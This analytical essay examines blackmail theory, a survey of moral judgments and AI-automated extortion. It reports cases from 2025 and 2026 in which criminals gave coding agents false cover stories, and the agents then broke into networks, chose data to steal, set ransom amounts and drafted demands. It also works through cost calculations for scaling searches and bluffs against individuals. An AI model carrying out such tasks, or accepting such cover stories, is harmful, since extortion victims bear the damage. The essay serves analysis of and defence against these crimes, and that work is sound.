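Each participant read eleven short stories in which a man called Brian threatens a man called Victor. They first answered questions about the features each theory relies on, such as whether Brian could repeat his demand. They then rated whether Brian deserved any criminal liability, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely). The researchers also scored two theories that locate the wrong outside the threat itself. Feinberg's asks whether the law should require or forbid the threatened act, and Isenbergh's is an economic account.

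| What Brian demands and threatens | Average rating | Theories that predicted the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,000, or he reports a killing | 2.5 | None |
| Pay for car repairs, or he sues | −2.5 | None |
| Come to work sober, get treatment and give to charity, or he tells the employer about a drinking problem | −1.6 | Lindgren |
| Pay $10,000, or he reveals that a bakery uses shop-bought cake mix | 1.3 | Feinberg |
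| Pay $4,000 for his work so far, or he publishes a damaging biography | 0.2 | No clear result |
| Pay $500, or he exposes cheating in a police exam | 1.6 | Fletcher |
| Withdraw from the police, or he exposes the cheating | −1.1 | Lindgren, Feinberg, Isenbergh |
| Cut down a tree, or he posts sexual photographs | 2.3 | Fletcher, Isenbergh |
| Pay $1,000, or he tells an anti-smoking employer about a cigar | 0.7 | Fletcher, Feinberg, Isenbergh |
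| Pay $1, or he reports a killing | 1.5 | Katz, Fletcher |
| Pay a penalty that the bank allows, or he forecloses, hoping to break up a marriage | −0.5 | Berman, Katz |

Without the biography, the Model Penal Code matched all ten results, Berman's theory nine, Katz's and Lindgren's eight each, Feinberg's and Isenbergh's seven each, and Fletcher's six. Fletcher's theory arguably matched seven, because participants' wish to punish Brian for the $500 exam demand fits it if they thought he could repeat the demand. They did think so, although the researchers meant the demand to be impossible to repeat.

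Lindgren's eight matches somewhat overstate how well his theory fits the ratings. On the nine stories that weren't controls, ratings averaged 0.63 where his theory predicted liability and −0.46 where it didn't. The gap was wider for Berman's theory, with averages of 1.17 and −0.82.

Berman's theory made one wrong prediction, in the case of the banker, who makes a demand that his employer has authorised but hopes it will end Victor's marriage. About 51 per cent of participants opposed liability and 40 per cent favoured it. Many people, then, don't think a bad motive makes a legitimate demand a crime.

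Participants were more willing to punish Brian when they thought disclosure would do more harm (median correlation 0.41). The size of the demand and the wrongfulness of Victor's secret made almost no difference (0.01 and 0.06, respectively). This suggests that people might judge an AI agent's $50 demand about as harshly as a $10,000 one if the secrets were equally damaging.

The $1 demand got a lower rating than the $1,000 demand over the same killing, but the two ratings aren't directly comparable. The $1,000 story was a control, and the researchers report excluding 35 people who gave unexpected answers to one or both controls, which would raise that story's average rating. (Some of their percentages, however, are calculated from all 129 participants.) In the $1 story, Brian also dislikes Victor and wants an admission of guilt to use against him later.

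The study can show that a theorist is wrong about what most people think, but not that most people are right. Participants may have learned from the law itself which threats count as crimes, and a larger, older group might also answer differently.

Berman's high score also has a weakness. To test his theory and Katz's, Robinson and colleagues asked participants whether Brian's main reason for carrying out the threat would be wrongful. A participant who says yes will probably want to punish Brian whatever theory of blackmail they hold. The question also concerns Brian's motives, while the current version of Berman's theory concerns beliefs. Robinson and colleagues accept that participants could agree with Berman and Katz about blackmail without sharing their views of what makes an act wrong.

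None of the stories involves an affair, and the study didn't test Nozick's or Elhauge's theory. Brian makes every threat himself. A follow-up could keep the demand the same and vary whether a person or an AI agent sends it and whether the operator has read the secret. If people punished all versions equally, the blackmailer's state of mind would seem to matter less to them than Berman's theory implies.

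### A hundred threats instead of one

Under the waste theory, a hundred $2 searches are no worse than one $200 search. If the threat itself is the wrong, a hundred demands are roughly a hundred times as bad as one, whatever the searches cost. On this view, an agent that notices the affair while sorting invoices and then demands money does the same wrong as one that spent a week looking for it.

None of the theorists offers a formula for adding up wrongs, but their theories suggest different things to count. Compare the administrator's single demand with an operator who sends 1,000 demands for $50, half of which succeed:

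| Theory | What to count | One demand for $10,000, paid | 1,000 demands for $50, half paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindgren | Recipients whose leverage the blackmailer uses | 1 | 1,000 |
| Nozick | Unproductive exchanges | 1 | 500 |
| Fletcher | People left fearing another demand | 1 | 500 or more, unless $50 is too little to count |
| Katz | Money taken or sought | $10,000 | $25,000 taken, $50,000 sought |
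| Berman and Elhauge | Coercive threats | 1 | Up to 1,000 |

Katz's measure shows the smallest increase, and he too would exempt a small enough demand. These exemptions matter because an operator could keep each demand just below whatever amount Katz or Fletcher considered serious. Neither the Model Penal Code's section on extortion nor the participants' ratings of the $1 demand support such an exemption.

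Berman's theory requires a separate justification for each disclosure. Some of the thousand spouses may have a strong claim to the truth, while others may be better off not knowing. An operator who threatens all the targets without considering any of them therefore wrongs each one separately. This makes it hard to argue that a single instruction to an agent is a single wrong, however many messages follow.

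Searches that lead to no demand aren't wrongs under any of these theories, though Murphy would object to the prying. Cheaper searching matters only because it leads to more threats. A safeguard that made each search ten times as expensive would prevent none of the wrong if operators still sent the same demands. Stopping half the demands would prevent about half the wrong, even if the safeguard cost operators nothing.

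## How far AI agents have automated extortion

The earlier examples assumed that a search costs $2. The actual cost matters to the waste theory, and it also affects how many threats there will be that are wrong under the other theories. The most detailed measurements come from Carlini and colleagues, whose model found an affair in Enron's emails in a test published in May 2025.

### Broad attacks and deep attacks

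Carlini and colleagues begin with a simple formula for what an attack is worth to a criminal, adapted from earlier research on ransomware:

**value = (profit per break-in × number of victims) − cost of finding a way in**

The last term is the same however many people the attack reaches, so criminals prefer attacks that work on many computers. In an invented example, a method of breaking in costs $50,000 to develop, works on 10,000 computers and earns $10 from each, for a profit of $50,000. Paying someone $200 per computer to search for something more valuable would add $2 million in costs.

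Ransomware avoids the expense of tailoring threats to each victim, because nearly everyone wants their files back. But someone with good backups may refuse to pay for the files and still pay a great deal to keep one message in them secret.

Attackers have therefore had to choose between putting months of skilled work into one rich target, such as a bank, and running the same crude attack on millions of people. Most people have never been worth months of work. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could let attackers tailor attacks to millions of people, because a model can read each victim's files and work out what that victim would pay most to protect.

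The administrator in the mailbox case already has permission to read the mail, so the last term of the formula is zero and only the cost of searching each mailbox remains.

### What it cost to find one affair

The easy part of the Enron test was finding passwords, card numbers and social security numbers, which existing software can also look for. The cheapest suitable language models found over 600 passwords, and more than 95 per cent of what they flagged was correct. A conventional tool found about 300, and just under 70 per cent of what it flagged was correct. Running the models on the whole collection cost $60 to $100, which is 40 to 67 cents per mailbox or 10 to 17 cents per password found. The conventional tool cost $1.50.

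The researchers sorted the emails into 150 sets, one per employee, and asked a model to describe everyone that employee wrote to. The model reported that one man discussed groceries with a woman who appeared to be his wife and was secretly meeting a coworker, though no single message was enough to show this. Of the models they tried, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably detect the affair, and running it on the whole collection would have cost "several thousand" dollars.

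If that means $3,000, the search cost $20 per mailbox and $3,000 per affair found. Paying a person to read 150 people's mail would cost far more, but the search found only one usable secret in 150 mailboxes, far fewer than the one in ten assumed earlier. If half the targets pay, each payment must be at least $6,000 to cover the search.

The yield is the least reliable number in this calculation. The researchers asked about relationships, so their test didn't count everything an employee might pay to hide. They also warn against reading much into the exact counts from Enron, because people wrote different things in email two decades ago. A phone today probably holds more secrets than an office mailbox did then.

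Their other tests suggest how much the yield depends on the material:

- **Phone calls.** A model went through 680 recorded Enron calls, about 23 hours of audio, for at most $15. It found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, at $5 each. A second pass over the transcripts, looking for things that would embarrass individual employees, cost less than $2.
- **Personal photographs.** Models examined 540 pictures that one of the researchers had taken in 2024. They recovered relatives' identities, addresses and dates of birth, and found medical information on a scanned invoice.
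- **Web images.** A model searched a million pictures at about one cent each and flagged 210 as financially sensitive. Only 12 really were. At that price, each real find cost more than $800.

Enron had a lot to hide, so $5 per incriminating call is not typical. Still, that is far less than the roughly $3,000 it cost to find the affair.

About 94 per cent of the flagged web images were false alarms, whereas the models were nearly always right about passwords. Carlini and colleagues confirm that the affair found in their affair search was real, but they don't count affairs that the model missed or wrongly reported, so that search has no comparable error rate.

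They also argue that mistakes hardly matter to criminals, since an attack that fails one time in ten loses only a tenth of its value. This is reasonable for break-ins, where a failed attempt can go unnoticed. But a blackmailer who accuses someone of an affair that never happened has alerted a person with little to lose by going to the police.

### Prices in late 2026

Carlini and colleagues thought their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but didn't expect this to last. They cite an estimate that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 over three years, depending on the task. If prices kept falling at those rates, they would have dropped by a factor of 3 to 30 in the year and a half since the test, and the $20 search would now cost between 67 cents and about $7.

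The table puts those prices into the earlier condition for a worthwhile search, ignoring punishment and assuming that half the targets pay:

| Cost per mailbox | Smallest payment if 1 mailbox in 150 holds a usable secret | Smallest payment if 1 in 10 does |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (the 2025 test) | $6,000 | $400 |
| $6.67 (slow fall in prices) | $2,000 | $133 |
| $2 (the earlier assumption) | $600 | $40 |
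| $0.67 (fast fall in prices) | $200 | $13 |

The lower prices are extrapolations, so a repeat of the Enron test with a current model would be better evidence. But the earlier $2 falls within the range and is close to the price of a public profile in the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. Mailbox size could affect the price as much as the model does. The Enron collection has only about 3,300 messages per employee, and a mailbox with ten times as many would cost roughly ten times as much to search.

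Breaking into companies has also become cheaper. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, describes a campaign that the security company Gambit reconstructed from the operator's server. Agents worked almost unattended and launched 105 attacks between 10 and 15 September, compromising at least 27 companies to some degree. If each attack cost $25, each compromised company cost about $97. The operator was stealing card numbers, and Sela doesn't describe any extortion, but an extortionist could use the same access.

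Some operators may pay nothing for the search. FulcrumSec, a gang that steals data and demands money to keep it private, said it had charged the analysis of one victim's files to an OpenAI account key stolen from that victim. In Ginsburg and Shechtman's example, which illustrates the waste theory, the blackmailer pays for the search. With a stolen key, the search uses just as much computing, but the blackmailer doesn't pay for it and so has no reason to limit searches to targets worth the cost.

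### Secrets without a name attached

A mailbox normally identifies its owner, but someone who confesses to an affair on an anonymous forum is safe from blackmail until somebody works out who wrote the post.

Language models can do some of the work of uncovering personal information. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models inferred personal attributes from people's writing and photographs. In their own test, models used only the visual cues in photographs to work out where a researcher had travelled. Chen and colleagues built an agent that could link an acceptance email to a particular researcher even though the name was blacked out.

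None of this shows how much it costs to identify the author of a forum post. A useful test would run a model on many anonymous accounts whose owners the experimenters already knew, and report how many it identified correctly, how many it got wrong and what each attempt cost. The errors would matter because an agent acting on one could send a demand about one person's secret to someone else.

### The first cases, 2025 to mid-2026

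Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the first large case. Anthropic found that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The criminal gave the agent a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. The agent helped break into the networks, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their own figures. The demands generally ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts but doesn't say whether anyone paid.

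The agent also wrote "profit plans" listing several ways to make money from each victim. In an example that Anthropic reconstructed, one option was to contact an organisation's major donors individually and threaten to disclose their donations, with a suggested price per donor. Of the recorded cases, this comes closest to automated blackmail of individuals, but Anthropic reports it as an option in a plan and doesn't describe any donor receiving a demand.

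Other early users of AI broke into many organizations but struggled to turn their access into money. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, cites a lone hacker who got into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks and a person in Ethiopia who hacked at least 14 companies.

According to Uren, FulcrumSec broke into companies by simple means that didn't need AI, then used AI to analyse what it had stolen. In June 2026 it announced that it had taken 700,717 files from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. FulcrumSec said that a team of AI agents had studied the company's private drug-discovery models, and that the data could save a competitor three to five years. It initially demanded $25 million. Uren doesn't report whether Novo Nordisk paid, but says that FulcrumSec has sometimes collected money from its victims.

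FulcrumSec's people chose the target and dealt with journalists, giving them polished AI-written reports to pressure victims. The figures about the stolen data come from the gang itself, which had a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

A ransomware gang called Aur0ra used AI mainly to break into its victims' systems. On a server the gang had accidentally left open, Gambit found 28 chat sessions between its hackers and an agent from the coding assistant Cursor. The hackers told the agent a false story to get it to carry out hundreds of operations, according to Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*. People set the agent's tasks, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* notes that it sometimes failed at them. Infosecurity Magazine counts ten victims in April and May 2026, while the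 Reuters reporter Satter counts at least seven, including a Belgian chemical company. These accounts don't mention the gang using AI to negotiate with victims, or any victim paying.

### JadePuffer and the missing key

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. As evidence, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, full of comments explaining why it was taking each step. When one login failed, the agent diagnosed the fault and sent a working fix 31 seconds later, faster than a person plausibly could have. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a company's database server, deleted the originals and wrote a ransom note.

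The extortion was badly botched, though. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data.

The address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the operator controls the wallet or a stranger collects whatever is sent there, so the receipts aren't evidence that this victim paid. Clark reports no payment.

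Press accounts disagree about the human role. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, presents the attack as one that no human directed. But Clark himself told an interviewer that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers, according to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. Somebody had also obtained the database password in an earlier break-in and supplied it to the operation. An analyst quoted in Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* complained that secondhand reports had overlooked the operator.

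The two descriptions are compatible if "start to finish" means the technical work, but the claim that no human directed the attack is misleading. JadePuffer is good evidence that an agent can carry out a break-in and write a demand. It provides little evidence about bargaining, because Sysdig describes no exchange with the victim.

### Setting the price and bargaining, October to December 2026

By October 2026, gangs were advertising AI as a way to set the ransom. According to research by the security company Positive Technologies, reported in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (Samusenko, 2026), a gang called TITAN claims to have a system that sorts stolen documents by confidentiality and picks out those most damaging to the victim's reputation. The system supposedly also looks for signs of tax evasion, then calculates the largest ransom the victim could certainly pay. TITAN says the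 system runs on the gang's own machines and processes up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour.

That speed is hard to believe if the system reads everything. Models process text in tokens, pieces of a few letters each, and 700 gigabytes of plain text would be roughly 175 billion tokens. Carlini and colleagues paid about $3 per million tokens in one of their 2025 tests. At that price, reading everything would cost around $525,000, and even at a hundredth of that price it would cost over $5,000. Company files contain many images and much formatting, so they may hold far less text. More likely, the system skips most of the files or uses a quicker method than reading to judge them. The gang may also have made the number up.

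Samusenko's article does not identify any victim of TITAN's system or report any payment, but it offers some independent support for the general trend. In private chats that later leaked, members of another gang, The Gentlemen, discussed building similar tools. They had less reason to boast to one another than TITAN has in public.

Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026) reports a November case in which Russian hackers stole about half a million files from a large Israeli company, including bank details and sensitive personal information about senior executives. The hackers asked an AI agent how much the company could afford to pay. It estimated $500,000 and helped them write the demand.

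The company's representative replied that such attacks usually cost victims $60,000 to $80,000, and that his manager would never approve anything close to the full sum. The hackers passed this on to the agent, which interpreted it as willingness to bargain and advised them to describe the payment as insurance instead of a penalty. People still relayed the messages and decided what to send. The article doesn't say whether the company paid.

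Accounts differ on who was behind the case and how they used AI. Israel National News describes a group that used AI after the theft, whereas NEWSru.co.il (2026) describes a single hacker who also used AI to break in. Gambit uncovered this case too, so much of the public record depends on one company's investigations.

At the end of November, a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms found that most had seen sharp increases in break-ins during October. Many put the rise at between 30 and 100 per cent. However, Sophos and Huntress saw no increase on the year before, and Rapid7 saw 41 per cent more incidents, but no more severe ones. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) gives the full results.

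In one case from the survey, an American firm gave in to a ransomware gang. When it tried to pay, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently," according to the head of the security company Sygnia. Claims Journal doesn't say whether the gang had used AI against the firm.

This is a single anecdote from an executive whose company was turning customers away, but if it is accurate, it suggests that this gang still relied on people to collect its money. A gang whose agent could handle payments alone would have little reason to keep a willing payer waiting. If people still do this work, easy break-ins would produce more victims than a gang's staff could deal with, at least until agents took over that work too.

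### Which parts of the work agents have taken over

None of these accounts describes an agent that bargained with a target and collected the money by itself. The table separates the stages for the cases with enough detail:

| Case | Choosing what to use | Setting or writing the demand | Bargaining | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 organisations, 2025 | Agent | Agent | Not reported | Not reported |
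| Novo Nordisk, June 2026 | Agents, by the gang's account | Unclear who set the sum | Not reported | Not reported |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Agent | Agent | None described | None reported |
| TITAN, October 2026 | AI system, by the gang's account | AI system, by the gang's account | Not reported | Not reported |
| Israeli company, November 2026 | Agent | Agent | People, with the agent's advice | Not reported |

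The payment column is the least satisfactory, and without better payment data nobody can tell whether AI makes extortion more profitable or only more common. Uren reports that a falling share of victims pay to keep stolen data private. Some gangs have responded by using AI to attack more companies, and others by using it to put more pressure on each one. Either response could still leave the gangs with less total income than before.

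It is also unclear how common AI-assisted extortion is. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a 2026 poll by the security company Semperis of 1,200 computing and security professionals. Of those whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks, 84 per cent said the attackers had used AI. In the FBI's figures for 2025, only about 2 per cent of extortion complaints mentioned AI.

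The two numbers cover different years and different kinds of victim, and both depend largely on victims' guesses. The 84 per cent figure also includes any use of AI, even using a chatbot to correct the grammar of a ransom note.

### Companies and ordinary people

Every identified target in these cases is an organisation. The donors in the 2025 profit plan and the executives in the Israeli files were ordinary potential targets for blackmail, but no account describes a separate demand to any of them. In sextortion, strangers threaten individuals on a large scale, but gangs could do that before they had agents.

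One explanation is that companies pay more. To match the $500,000 demand with payments of $1,000, an operator would need 500 people to pay. If half of all targets pay and one mailbox in 150 holds a usable secret, the operator would have to search 150,000 mailboxes, which would cost $300,000 even at $2 each. The operator would also have to run a thousand separate negotiations, which a gang too busy to take one company's money could not do by hand.

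If one mailbox in ten held a usable secret, however, the operator would need to search only 10,000 mailboxes, at a cost of $20,000. A large employer's mail system might hold that many. A gang that had already broken in to extort the company could also search the staff's mail without spending more to gain access.

The other explanation is that such blackmail happens and nobody hears about it. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the criminal was using Anthropic's service, and Gambit found the Aur0ra chats on an exposed server. Companies hire investigators who publish what they find, but somebody who pays $50 to hide an affair is not going to hire one. No AI provider monitors an operator who runs a freely downloadable model. If agents were blackmailing millions of people, some of them would complain, so the absence of known cases is decent evidence that this isn't happening yet, but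 much weaker evidence that agents aren't blackmailing a few thousand.

Researchers could measure the yield directly by asking volunteers to run an agent over their own mail, on their own computers. The volunteers would report only whether the agent found anything they would pay a stranger to keep quiet about, and roughly how much they would pay. The result would probably be too low, because people with the most to hide might decline to take part, but it would still be a better guide than one affair at Enron.

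Measuring how often the crime happens would take a large survey of the general public. If one adult in a thousand received such a demand in a year, a survey of 10,000 people would find only about ten of them. The survey would have to ask what the message contained, because a criminal can send the same vague threat to thousands of people without searching anyone's mail. A demand that quoted a private message would be far better evidence that a person or an AI agent had read the target's mail.

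## Whether an automated extorter's threats and promises are believed

An extorter can profit from a secret only if the target believes that refusing will lead to exposure and that paying will prevent it. In the mailbox case, the employee has reason to doubt both. An administrator who tells the spouse after a refusal earns nothing and gives up the only hold over the employee. An administrator who has been paid can always ask again, a risk emphasized in Fletcher's theory.

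### Why visible blackmail is rare

The blogger Katja Grace asks in *Where's all the blackmail* why she sees so little blackmail. She argues that plenty of people have done something embarrassing, that evidence of it often isn't hard to get, and that quite a few people seem to have no scruples. A blackmailer would have to spread a secret fairly widely to embarrass someone properly, so some of these disclosures should have reached her, but she isn't sure that any have.

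Grace suggests that blackmailers may fear retaliation, because they confront their victims directly and a victim may tell everybody. Grace also suggests that blackmail may be common but private, because blackmailers mostly ask for sums their targets will pay. Berman explained the shortage of prosecutions similarly. A contributor to *What societies have ever had legal or accepted blackmail*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that when blackmail works, the secret and the payment stay hidden.

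Failed blackmail may be hidden too. A commenter on Grace's post points out that exposing someone who has refused brings in no money, uses up the blackmailer's leverage and adds to the legal risk. Even if the secret comes out, it may look like any other scandal of unknown origin.

The shortage of visible cases could therefore mean either that nearly all targets pay or that many refuse and hear nothing more. To find out which, researchers could survey people who refused a demand and ask whether the blackmailer carried out the threat.

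### How a criminal ban can guarantee silence

Targets won't pay much for a promise that the blackmailer can break freely, but Isenbergh (1993) argued in *Blackmail From A to C* that making blackmail a crime makes the promise more believable. He wrote, in a passage that Berman quotes, that a blackmailer who risks prosecution "can now sell A a much higher likelihood of silence".

While the affair is secret, the employee will hesitate to report the demand, because a trial might reveal the affair. Once the administrator has told the spouse, the employee has much less to lose and can hand the messages to the police. The risk of prison therefore gives the administrator a strong reason to keep the bargain. Knowing this, the employee will pay more, and the higher price gives other people more reason to look for secrets. Berman concludes that the ban might deter a little blackmail, but might also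 increase it.

Isenbergh would let courts enforce a contract for silence if the two people already knew each other, which he treats as a rough sign that the blackmailer had not paid to find the secret. He would exclude secrets about crimes and torts (wrongs that a victim can sue over). Under this rule, the administrator's deal with the employee would probably be binding, but a deal with a stranger's agent would not.

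Gómez and Ganuza (2002), in *Civil and criminal sanctions against blackmail*, found a similar guarantee in contract law. In their model, a target whose secret has come out always sues for a refund. The administrator would therefore lose the $10,000 by talking, which makes the promise of silence believable. For this reason, the model predicts that court-ordered refunds would do little to discourage blackmail.

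Berman doubts that targets would always sue, because a lawsuit would bring publicity and they would struggle to prove what they had paid. It could also cost more than it recovered, since each side usually pays its own lawyers in the United States, unlike in Spain, where Gómez and Ganuza work. His more serious objection is that Gómez and Ganuza's main comparison leaves out the contract rule that would best discourage blackmail. Under that rule, courts would ignore the deal and order neither damages nor a refund, so the administrator could keep the money and still talk.

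Gómez and Ganuza accept that a blackmailer who deals with someone only once may have little reason to keep quiet, but they think repeated dealings change this. A blackmailer with many targets may want a reputation for keeping promises. One who collects small sums from the same target at intervals would lose the next payment by talking. Berman answers that the state could ban blackmailers from advertising or forming companies. Those measures would hamper a firm like Epstein's Blackmail, Inc., but someone who uses AI agents for blackmail needs neither advertisements nor a company.

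### When nobody can find the extorter

Isenbergh's guarantee works only if the police could find the blackmailer. Suppose a conviction would cost a blackmailer the equivalent of $100,000. If a report to the police gives an even chance of convicting the administrator, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $50,000. For an anonymous operator abroad, the chance might be one in 10,000 and the expected cost $10, so the operator would gain by selling the secret for $20.

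But the risk of prosecution also weakens the original threat. If the employee refuses and the administrator tells the spouse, the employee is as free to call the police as if the administrator had broken a promise. Shavell thought the added risk of getting caught was probably the main drawback of carrying out a threat, though he noted that a blackmailer could usually disclose the secret anonymously.

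Anonymity therefore makes the threat more believable and the promise less so. A rational target weighs both:

**most the target will pay = harm of exposure × (chance of exposure after refusing − chance of exposure after paying)**

Suppose exposure would cost the employee $20,000. With a known administrator, the employee might expect a 50 per cent chance of exposure after refusing and 5 per cent after paying, so paying would reduce the expected loss by $9,000. An anonymous operator might raise those chances to 90 and 60 per cent, and paying would then reduce it by only $6,000. If the operator could lower the chance of exposure after payment to 30 per cent, the reduction would be $12,000. These percentages are invented, but they show that an operator gains little from a frightening threat if the target expects exposure even after paying.

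### Automatic threats and empty ones

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, wrote that threats have "a certain built-in implausibility" because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off or be irrational. He listed four ways to make a threat more believable. The threatener can become irrevocably bound to act, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

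An operator who tells an agent to write to the recipient after every refusal comes close to the first method. After the employee refuses, nobody has to decide to carry out the threat even though doing so would earn nothing. The standing instruction provides the commitment that a one-off threat needs in Shavell and Spier's model.

But the employee can't see the instruction, so an operator can claim that exposure is automatic when it isn't. An operator who can still cancel the exposure also isn't committed to it. Automation doesn't strengthen the promise of silence in a comparable way. A target can observe exposure, but the promised silence has no end date, and no target can confirm that every copy of a message has been deleted.

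Victims may also be unsure whether the extorter has anything to reveal. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) examined 452 attacks recorded by the Dutch police and a company that helps victims respond. Where the researchers believed the criminals had stolen data, 37.5 per cent of victims paid, compared with 28.9 per cent where they believed the criminals had not. Theft may not explain the whole difference, because the criminals also demanded far more when they had stolen data, which suggests that those victims were richer.

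The study describes six victims whose attackers claimed to have their data. Four received no proof and were not convinced, and none of their data appeared on a leak site. Two of these four paid anyway because they couldn't restore their files. The other two victims received a list of stolen files. One had backups but paid to protect customers' data. The other decided from the list that the files didn't matter and refused to pay, and the gang published them.

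Proof can therefore lead a victim to refuse payment as well as persuade one to pay. Meurs and colleagues also built a game-theoretic model and set its values to resemble real attacks. Its most likely outcome is that criminals claim to have stolen data whether or not they have. In a related model, Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright (2023) add that attackers struggle to tell what the stolen files are worth. An AI agent that reads the files would reduce the attacker's uncertainty, but the victim would still have to guess whether any data had been stolen.

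An extorter can also send the same bluff to many people without searching for anything. If one recipient in 10,000 pays $500, each message brings in an average of five cents, so the bluffer profits if sending it costs less than that. An extorter who spends $2 on a real search of each person, and gets $50 from one in twenty, makes an average of 50 cents per person after search costs. A bluffer who reaches ten times as many people makes as much in total, before sending costs, but has nothing to carry out the threat with when they refuse.

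If automated extorters bluffed on a large scale, genuine threats would become less believable. A demand that quoted a private message would still stand out from the bluffs, but one that quoted only what an agent could find on public pages would prove little, however well informed it sounded.

### Broken promises to delete data

Companies that pay ransomware gangs rely on the gangs to keep their promises. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, found that gangs mostly kept them. Of 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, 119 ended in payment. Three of the victims that paid never received a key to unlock their files, and eight received one that at first worked badly or not at all. At least nine, or 7.6 per cent, faced a further demand. One gang accepted €10,000, then said that this was the price per server and asked for about €1.3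 million. None of the repeat demands concerned data that a gang had failed to delete.

A victim can test a decryption key within minutes but has no way to check that stolen data has been deleted. When police forces took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to destroy. Many advisers had recommended paying LockBit because it seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its word, according to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) by Coveware, a company that helps victims handle extortion. Even earlier, gangs had supplied faked files as proof of deletion, according to ITPro's *Ransomware gangs pretend to delete stolen data to extort victims twice*.

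One would expect this pattern from a gang that cares only about its reputation. A decryption key that doesn't work damages that reputation at once, but a secretly kept copy of the stolen data may not be discovered for years.

SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) summarises data from the security company Proofpoint, in which 22 per cent of British victims who paid faced further extortion. That is worse than the figure in the earlier police study, but the police study covers different years and another country, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

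A gang may also lose control of what it knows. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes leaked chats from a gang that steals files from law firms. The chats named several victims that had paid to keep their incidents private, even though the gang may have intended to keep its word.

An operator with thousands of targets has more reason than the administrator to build a reputation for silence. But an employee who receives a demand over an affair can't ask earlier targets how they fared, because those targets are hiding too. Corporate victims at least have advisers who compare cases, such as GuidePoint Security. Its *Awkward adolescence increased risks among immature ransomware operators* concludes that small, opportunistic groups without an established name are substantially more likely to deceive victims and extort them again. If agents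 let more people enter the trade, more demands will come from extorters nobody has heard of. The trade is already fragmented, with no gang accounting for more than 6 per cent of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026.

As more extorters enter the market, several may also hold the same secret. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a software company. After somebody reportedly paid to have them deleted, a separate group turned out to have kept samples and the names of the affected organisations, according to Coveware.

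The formula above shows what this does to the value of a payment. Suppose that exposure would cost a target $1,000, that each unpaid operator has an even chance of exposing the secret, and that operators always keep their word once paid:

| Operators who hold the secret | Chance of exposure if the target pays nobody | Chance if the target pays one | Most that one payment is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
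| 1 | 50% | 0% | $500 |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | $250 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75% | $125 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 93.8% | $31 |

The target might pay $875 in total if three operators could all settle at once. But each would want to be paid first, and the target cannot know how many others are waiting. Rival blackmailers could therefore ruin one another's business, as Block expected, even while the secret was still safe, because paying any one of them would buy too little protection.

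Targets may be unable to tell an extorter's rivals from its partners. ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Scam Group Claims It Can Help Delete Stolen Data* (2026) describes a group called Ransom Busters, which offers to break into a ransomware gang's servers and delete a victim's stolen data for $20,000 to $60,000. Researchers think the group is probably the same criminals, or people connected with them, charging the victim a second time.

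### Who still pays

Most figures on payment come from companies that sell security or negotiation services, and the figures differ widely. Among Coveware's own cases in the third quarter of 2025, 23 per cent of all victims paid, as did 19 per cent of those who had suffered only data theft, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. GuidePoint also counts its own clients, whose cases are often severe and many of whom are insured, as Hinton (2026) notes in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*. Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, reports figures from the telecoms company Verizon and from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a rate only for victims whose files the attackers had encrypted.

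| Compiled by | Period or report | Victims counted | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | Second quarter of 2026 | Own cases, data theft only | 15% |
| GuidePoint, in Hinton | Third quarter of 2026 | 29 of its own clients | Just under 21% |
| Chainalysis, in Trent | 2025 | Ransomware victims | About 28% |
| Verizon, in Trent | 2026 report | Ransomware victims | 31% |
| Sophos | 2026 report | Victims with encrypted files | 48% |
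| Proofpoint, in SC Media | July 2026 | Extorted organisations worldwide | 54% |

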